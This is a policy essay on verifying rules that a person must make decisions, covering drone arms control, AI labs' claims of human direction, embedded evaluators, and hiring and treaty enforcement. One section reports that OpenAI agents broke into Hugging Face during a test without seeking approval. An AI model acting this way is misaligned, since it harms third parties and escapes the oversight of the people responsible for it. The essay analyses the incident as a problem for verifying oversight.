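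Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone too. They suggested that states might do better to regulate behaviour than to limit capabilities, even though a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. A human-decision rule regulates behaviour that outsiders can't see, so rules on where drones may fly or what they may hit fit the suggestion better.

### When an army would rather keep a person in charge

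All these calculations assume that an army wants to cheat, but it may not. A machine that chooses its own targets can hit its owner's troops or start a fight that its government did not want. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. If commanders find human control useful, or if accidents frighten both sides, R is higher than T. The temptation T − R and the threshold are then both negative, so an army would comply even if nobody could catch it cheating.

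This is an assurance game, which Jervis described using Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each would rather have the stag, and gives up on it only if he fears that someone else will. Mutual compliance and mutual cheating are both stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

Suppose that an army's payoff is R = 4 if both sides comply, T = 3 if only it cheats, P = 2 if both cheat and S = 0 if only it complies. If it thinks that its rival will comply with probability u, complying is worth 4u and cheating is worth 3u + 2(1 − u), so complying is better if u is above two-thirds. If better air defences raise S to 1, the threshold falls to one-half. Verification is easier in this game because it only has to reassure a willing partner. An incident hotline or a demonstration could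 do that, though neither would stop a determined cheat.

The argument is most convincing for nuclear launch, where leaders' own interests already support the rule. It is weaker for small attack drones, because requiring an operator becomes a handicap once the enemy jams the radio link. Two armies could therefore be in an assurance game in peacetime and a prisoner's dilemma a week into a war. A rule that had held for ten years would then fail when each side most wanted the other to keep it.

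### Telling the games apart

Rivals might also be in one of two other situations. If both armies see mutual use of the autonomous mode as the worst outcome, the game is Chicken. Each army then has a reason to switch its drones first and to do so openly, in the hope that its rival will hold back to avoid disaster. If both armies would rather have autonomous drones on both sides than on neither, they are in a deadlock, and no inspection system can help. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raised a similar point, that one has to ask why rivals would negotiate at all before asking how to make an agreement enforceable.

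| Game | Order of results, best first | Behaviour to expect | What detection can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Uses the autonomous mode whenever it expects to get away with it | Deter, if likely enough |
| Assurance | R, T, P, S | Switches only after the rival does, and would switch back | Reassure |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Switches first and shows it | Deter, if the rival would really respond |
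| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Refuses the rule even with good verification | Nothing |

The best evidence would be what armies do when no rule binds them. An army that has a reliable autonomous mode but keeps its operators whenever the radio link works probably values them, while one that drops them as soon as the software is good enough does not. The use of fibre-optic drones in Ukraine may mean that both armies want a pilot, or only that the software was not yet good enough to replace one. Their choice will be stronger evidence as the software improves.

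Timing would also help show which game the armies are in. In an assurance game, an army should adopt the autonomous mode after its rival does, and pull back after a serious accident if the rival does the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should adopt the mode as soon as it works, whatever the rival does. Outsiders would need to date both sides' first autonomous attacks, which has been hard even in Ukraine.

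Planning papers would be better evidence still, but they usually stay secret for decades. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It never considered the case where neither built. A general staff that leaves out the same case when it plans its drones may act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its government would prefer mutual restraint.

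Governments can also test a state that says it opposes a rule only because nobody could verify it. They could invite it to try sealed recorders on a few of its own consoles, with no foreign access to the videos. If it agreed, that would be some evidence that it wants the rule to work. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since Iraq refused inspections even though it had no weapons to hide.

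## Can AI companies hold one another and their customers to human-decision rules?

AI developers face a problem similar to the two armies', since one that waits for a person to approve each step may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both claim that people still direct or supervise their research. In autumn 2026 they began admitting outside evaluators, who can see far more than a competitor could but mostly study questions other than whether that claim is true. Their customers' decisions are harder to check.

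### Who directs the research

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It made this claim while announcing an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

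By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text the agents produced. That fits the company's claim but is weak evidence for it. Choosing a research direction can take one sentence, while carrying it out can take thousands of lines of code, so agents could make many of the choices and still write almost nothing but code.

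Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the rest, the agent finished without help, which would probably break a rule that a person must approve every step, but not a rule that a person must set the task and judge the result.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models as the raters, and they may share the blind spots of the model they were rating. An outsider could test the figure by having people or another company's model rate a random sample of the same tasks, but would need Anthropic's records. It is also hard to guess whether Anthropic would rather the figure be too high or too low. The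 company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators.

### The four claims in a laboratory

Suppose a company promises that a person will approve every large training run. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could compare login records with what the staff remember to check whether a person gave the command and had the authority to do so, but a competitor without that access could not.

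The third claim, about information and time, is harder to support. At OpenAI's ratio, each person's eight-hour day corresponds to almost 25 hours of agents' work. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing it would have less than five minutes for each agent-hour. Much of that work may not need review, but at Anthropic, human code review had become the bottleneck by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a bottleneck gives managers a reason to shorten reviews, which makes approvals more likely to become a formality.

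It is hardest to show that a record of decisions is complete, because agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that August that it had found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A log of human approvals would not have contained the decision to attack, because the agents had not requested approval. Hugging Face noticed this attack, but there may be no outsider to notice a decision that stays inside the company.

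### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so that they could verify whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also conceded that in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

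Anthropic's first team came from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described the terms in October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described each one's role.

| Company | Evaluator | Access or subject | Main limit |
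|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (six staff) | Office, company hardware, and internal systems roughly as the company's own risk staff see them | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and intervention records | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
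| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Two set assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The company's own tests of how models behave after training | Six-week pilot |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators cannot own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But both companies choose who evaluates them.

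OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Access to staff matters especially for human-decision rules, because colleagues may know that someone approves things without reading them even when the logs look normal.

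OpenAI's assessors will study what its models do and whether its safeguards would detect bad behaviour. The listed subjects don't include who sets research priorities or who approves a training run, though Apollo's intervention records may show when people stepped in.

A separate METR study of Anthropic came closer. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks, though without unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Its evidence on people's role was less direct. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR wrote that it had been told that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. The Indian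 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* put this more firmly, stating that human researchers "remain in control of the process".

Readers cannot easily check even the main findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A competitor therefore has to trust METR's judgment of evidence it cannot see.

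The other remedy of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. The accord has no common auditor or agreed testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* concern model behaviour such as hacking, and none requires a person to approve anything. So an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls worked even if AI agents chose all its research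 projects.

### What a supplier sees of its customers

In 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US Defense Department over the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei later cited the clash to defend his company's record against a critic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that this and the other decisions Amodei listed had been costly, but thought that outside considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. A promise that a person will approve each attack would go beyond American policy.

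A supplier that wins such a promise still has to check that it is kept. OpenAI has claimed that it can check its own limits because it supplies its models only through the cloud and monitors their use. Suppose an army's drones send pictures to a model in the supplier's data centre, and the model labels one of them as a truck. The supplier sees the picture, the label and the time. It cannot tell from these whether an operator then looked at the truck and ordered the shot or the army's software passed the label straight to the drone, because the request is the same in both cases.

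If an AI company supplies its model only through the cloud, the model cannot choose a target for a drone that has lost its radio link. But the model could choose the target before the link is lost, and the drone could then fly to the coordinates without a link.

If the model runs on the customer's own machines, the supplier sees neither the requests nor the replies. Any logs the customer may send are only its own account of what happened. Attestation could show which version of the model the machines were running, but it has the same weaknesses as the drone's security chip. Enforcement is weaker too, because a supplier can cut off a cloud customer within minutes but may have no way to disable a copy on an army's computers.

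Suppliers could be more useful in checking civilian decisions, because a cloud supplier is well placed to keep an independent ledger like the one Dai and colleagues used. If an insurer's software requested 5,000 draft refusals in a month and its log showed that doctors had reviewed 4,000, the insurer would have to explain what happened to the other 1,000. But a supplier has little reason to report a paying customer, and METR's team at Anthropic could not make the comparison because it is not allowed to see customer data.

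### A promise to pause

Anthropic has also changed a promise about its own conduct. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it must add as its models become more dangerous, once included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

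Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave reasons for continuing AI development that also help to explain the change. He thought pausing was infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also argued that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it leads.

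This is the fear of being the only one who complies. The new condition, which makes Anthropic's duty to pause depend on its lead, resembles Jervis's point that a state with a wide margin of safety can safely wait. But an army can see some of its rival's air defences, while a developer's best models may be unreleased. METR's study covered three recent Anthropic models that the public had never used. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether Anthropic has the required lead, and Anthropic judges this itself.

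Anthropic also judges when its own models reach the thresholds in its policy, and outsiders have questioned one of these judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had also crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

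Anthropic at least changed its promise openly, as Russia did when it dropped its no-first-use pledge. Competition does not always prevent restraint. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

A competitor would have trouble confirming such restraint from outside. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its new model, Astra, to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. Sensors measuring a data centre's power use would hardly have registered the change.

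### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Developers could reduce the fear of being the first to slow down by agreeing to do so together, but competition law limits what they may agree to. It generally forbids rivals to fix prices or restrict output together, because customers then pay more or get less. If two developers agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat this as restricting output, even if their motive was safety. A shared rule that a person must approve each large training run would probably be easier to defend, because it looks more like a safety standard.

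Checking the agreement could cause a second legal problem, because each company would want to see the other's training plans and release dates, and companies can use that information to coordinate against their customers. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. If a law set the limit, the companies would not need an agreement with one another. The White House accord is not such a law, although its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards.

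An evaluator that works at several companies could reduce the secrets they must exchange by telling each company only whether the others had kept the rule. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither has asked it to do this, and it would have to keep each company's secrets from the other. Anthropic generally withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. METR researchers outside the embedded team, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see that team's work.

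## What can be done when a breach is suspected but not proved?

An evaluator inside an AI company, like an inspector working with a state's sealed records, will often suspect a breach without being able to prove it. For that suspicion to lead to a penalty, someone has to raise it, obtain the records, judge them and impose the penalty. Firms answer to authorities that can do all of this, though they may not do it well. Between states, punishment is often the easiest step, because a government can punish a rival without first proving anything.

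### Thirty-two companies in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that screen applicants with hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the software is used. The law doesn't require a human decision, but it applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule a person. An employer's duties therefore depend on how much a person decides, and the employer is the first to judge that.

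In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, sent their notices by email, or decided that their recruiters' opinions outweighed the software's score. Outsiders could not tell which explanation applied, a condition the researchers called "null compliance".

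Employers also have a reason to publish nothing. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad result could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In nearly all the published audits, the groups' pass rates were above four-fifths of the most successful group's rate, the usual American warning level. The software may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

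The city agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law relied mostly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its commissioner told the city council that the agency had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI and had been given no new resources for the job. Auditors for the state comptroller then called the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

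The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 are real, the agency caught about 6% of them, well below the 20% needed for deterrence in the inspection game example. The agency has since accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the software.

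Better reviewers would still lack a common method. The city's rules let each bias auditor decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

### A person to corroborate the dismissal

California has gone further. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on software, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or from other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use a result that this person cannot corroborate, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

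The law also gives the worker information to start from. An employer that relied primarily on software must say so in writing, confirm that a person corroborated the result, and name a contact. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used (National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* lists these duties). If the employer's notice is false, the labour commissioner, the attorney general or a local prosecutor can use it as evidence.

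But the statute does not define "primarily". The delivery company could show its manager the software's score beside a customer rating and an attendance sheet, and argue that no single item was primary. It would then send no notice, and the driver would know as little as a New York job applicant. Many drivers have no protection at all, because legislators dropped gig workers from the bill, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). The European rulings on whether Uber's reviewers really made the decisions might help a Californian judge decide questions of corroboration, but they would not be binding.

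A second 2026 California law bars clinics and hospitals from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. That rule is even harder to enforce from paperwork alone, because a doctor's signature looks the same whether or not the doctor exercised any judgement.

### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act, which classes software for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, requires employers to keep some of the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities.

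Employers were due to start meeting these duties on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) also exempts systems already in use on those dates until their design is significantly changed, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A delivery company that installs dismissal software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without owing these duties.

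If a company has to keep a log for only six months, a driver who sues in the seventh month may find that the company has lawfully deleted it. Draft rules in Illinois would make employers keep their AI notices and related records for four years, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

The log may not name the reviewer either. The Act specifically requires logs to identify who checked a result only for systems that recognise people remotely by their face or body. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warned in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that many teams point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a record of the reviewer's name, their power to decide, and what happened when the system misbehaved.

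European authorities have much stronger powers to obtain any existing records. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems built into the largest online platforms. The Office needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open an investigation. Its officials can enter offices, copy files, question staff and order a company to preserve data. A company that defies such an order can be fined under the same provision as one that breaches the Act, so it gains little by withholding the logs. The Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it cooperates.

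The AI Office must also show the company its preliminary findings before deciding, and the EU Court of Justice can cancel or increase the fine. But most employers buy their software from someone else and answer to a national authority that may have no more expertise than New York's.

### When a missing log counts against its keeper

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with a company that will not produce its evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump is meant to wait for a nurse's confirmation, and a patient receives an overdose:

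1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as the pump's log.
3. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
4. The manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise.

This would not help the dismissed driver, because the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, and allows claims against makers and sellers but not against an employer that uses the product. Defendants must also disclose only the evidence they have, so a maker that deleted its log before the dispute may escape this presumption. In 2022 the Commission proposed a similar presumption against organisations that use high-risk AI and withhold evidence about it, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

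American labour law has had a tougher rule since 1946. Workers at the Mt. Clemens Pottery Company claimed unpaid wages, but their employer had not kept the proper records of their hours that the law required. The Supreme Court decided that the workers needed only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of their unpaid work, which the employer then had to disprove. The employer could not benefit from its own failure to keep records. If the same rule applied to dismissals, a company with no record of the manager's review would have to show in some other way that the review took place.

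### An inspection that no state has requested

Suspicions between states come from intelligence services, victims and private groups. Gubrud and Altmann described the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which campaign groups run, as the de facto verifier of the landmine ban, and wanted a similar body for autonomous weapons. Under their proposal, national laws would require soldiers and citizens to report violations and refuse to take part in them.

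The treaty organisation could ask for an attack's sealed record if "sufficient evidence" supported the suspicion, but Gubrud and Altmann did not define that threshold. A low threshold would let an enemy demand the record of every strike and study how the operators work. If the treaty required evidence as strong as that from Zaporizhzhia, hardly any strike would qualify. A treaty could instead give each party a fixed number of requests a year and let it choose which strikes to use them on.

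The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the boldest procedure of this kind. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival and has up to 108 hours after they arrive to give them access inside the site. It may cover equipment and log off computers if it tries to address the suspicion in some other way.

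No party has ever used the procedure. An accuser would have to reveal some of what its spies know, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused could demand an inspection in return. The procedure may have deterred some cheating anyway, but nobody can measure that. For drones, 108 hours is enough time to change the software many times, so an accuser would have to request the sealed records.

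### Four years to suspend Syria's vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed its government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed renewing the team's mandate. The parties to the Convention then voted, 82 to 24, to let the OPCW identify the attackers itself.

In April 2020 a new OPCW team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on two days in March 2017, and chlorine on another. The team had bomb fragments, witnesses, and samples whose impurities matched Syria's method of making sarin. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. It did not do so, and in April 2021 the parties voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

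The team could not establish who in the chain of command had given the orders, but that did not matter much, because dropping sarin is a breach no matter who ordered it. Under a human-decision rule, whether a breach occurred depends on the order itself, so evidence of the same quality would not settle the case.

### Costs that need less proof

Governments have imposed heavier costs than a lost vote, often on evidence that outsiders could not examine.

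| Response | Evidence it rested on | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French air strikes on Syria (2018) | Their own intelligence and reports from the town of Douma | The three governments |
| Suspension of Syria's vote (2021) | Published findings of the OPCW team | The parties, by a two-thirds majority |
| American withdrawal from the treaty on medium-range missiles (2019) | Mostly secret intelligence on Russian missile tests | The United States, with NATO's support |
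| American refusal to share missile data under the New START treaty (2023) | Russia's open refusal of inspections and data | The United States |
| American sanctions on two Chinese firms over Russia's Garpiya drones (2024) | Intelligence on who helped to make them | The US Treasury |

The United States, Britain and France launched air strikes on Syria in April 2018, a week after the chemical attack on Douma and before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. The OPCW did not formally blame Syria for the attack until January 2023. The three governments punished Syria quickly, but they could not have undone the strikes if they had been wrong.

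The missile case took much longer. The United States first publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. It said Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one, and that only the two kinds of test together showed the missile was banned. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. After the withdrawal, Russia still had its missile, and both countries were free to build more.

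Matching a rival's conduct is the easiest response for an army with drones, because it can switch its own to autonomous mode within minutes. It has to convince only its own government that the rival broke the rule, so an army that already wanted to use the mode could make the accusation as a pretext. International law may also forbid matching. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by another's material breach can suspend a treaty towards the offender, but not provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. Gubrud and Altmann left open whether their proposed convention would be an arms control treaty, an extension of humanitarian law, or both. If the rule exists to protect civilians, one army's breach does not free the other to let machines choose human targets. Matching more narrowly, for example by firing autonomously only at the enemy's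 uncrewed vehicles, would avoid most of that problem.

Sanctions on suppliers need the least proof. The US Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign firm if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the firm acts against American security interests. A part from a wreck may be enough to identify the supplier, and nobody has to establish whether the drone was operating autonomously or under remote control. Sanctions therefore do not enforce a human-decision rule very precisely. They would make processors scarcer for remotely controlled drones as well as autonomous ones, and cheap modules can pass through many resellers.

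### If a lost record meant guilt

The treaty could also treat an attack as a breach if the machine's owner cannot produce a sealed record that matches the stored hash. This rule would remove any reason to destroy incriminating files, and the accuser would not have to prove what the machine did in its last seconds.

How often the rule would be wrong depends on how often innocent records disappear. Let b be the share of attacks that broke the rule, h the chance that the record of such an attack is missing, and l the chance that the record of a lawful attack is missing. The probability that an attack with a missing record was a breach is then:

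P = bh / (bh + (1 − b)l)

Suppose 2% of attacks broke the rule and the owner hid the records of 90% of them. A firm with good backups might accidentally lose one in a thousand records of attacks that followed the rule, so P, the chance that a missing record hides a breach, is 95%. An army under shellfire might lose one in twenty, and P falls to 27%. Presuming that a missing record hides a breach would be fair to the firm, but it would be wrong about the army nearly three times out of four.

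In November 2002 the Security Council demanded a full account of Iraq's weapons and warned that false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs on Iran in the 1980s than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of agent unaccounted for. In February 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". The United States and Britain invaded the following month. American investigators later found scattered old munitions but no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991. The invasion had other motives, but gaps in Iraq's old war records were a large part of the public case for it.

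The International Court of Justice took a more careful approach in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors. The judges refused to presume that Albania was guilty just because it controlled the waters. But since this control made direct proof hard to get, they allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, and found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Britain refused to hand over its own naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. A drone treaty could also allow circumstantial evidence, but let investigators count withheld records against whoever withheld them. A missing record would not prove a breach, but it would allow investigators to rely on weaker evidence, such as a reaction too fast for a human operator.

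A treaty could also make innocent losses rarer. It could require owners to copy each record to two sites behind the front within a day, and to report a destroyed console immediately, before anyone asks for its records. The pattern of losses would then help distinguish concealment from accident. Suppose an army loses 5% of its records overall but cannot produce 8 of the 20 that outsiders request after suspicious strikes. A gap that large would occur by chance about three times in a million. This assumes that records of suspicious strikes are no more likely to be lost than others, but records of strikes in the heaviest fighting probably are. The first response to such a pattern should therefore be a larger audit, with a formal accusation only if the gaps continue.

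Someone would still have to decide when the gaps had gone on too long. Britain and Albania both accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the Corfu Channel case, but Albania did not settle the compensation until the 1990s. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the court's general jurisdiction. The permanent members can also veto action on complaints over biological weapons. Russia rejects the OPCW team's findings on Syria.

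The rule for challenge inspections could be adapted to get around a veto. The parties could choose a panel of experts in advance, and the panel's findings would stand unless three-quarters of the parties voted to reject them. An accused state would then need the support of many states to block a finding, instead of just one. But the military powers would have to accept the panel before any accusation arose, and in Geneva they have not yet accepted even a duty to make attacks traceable.
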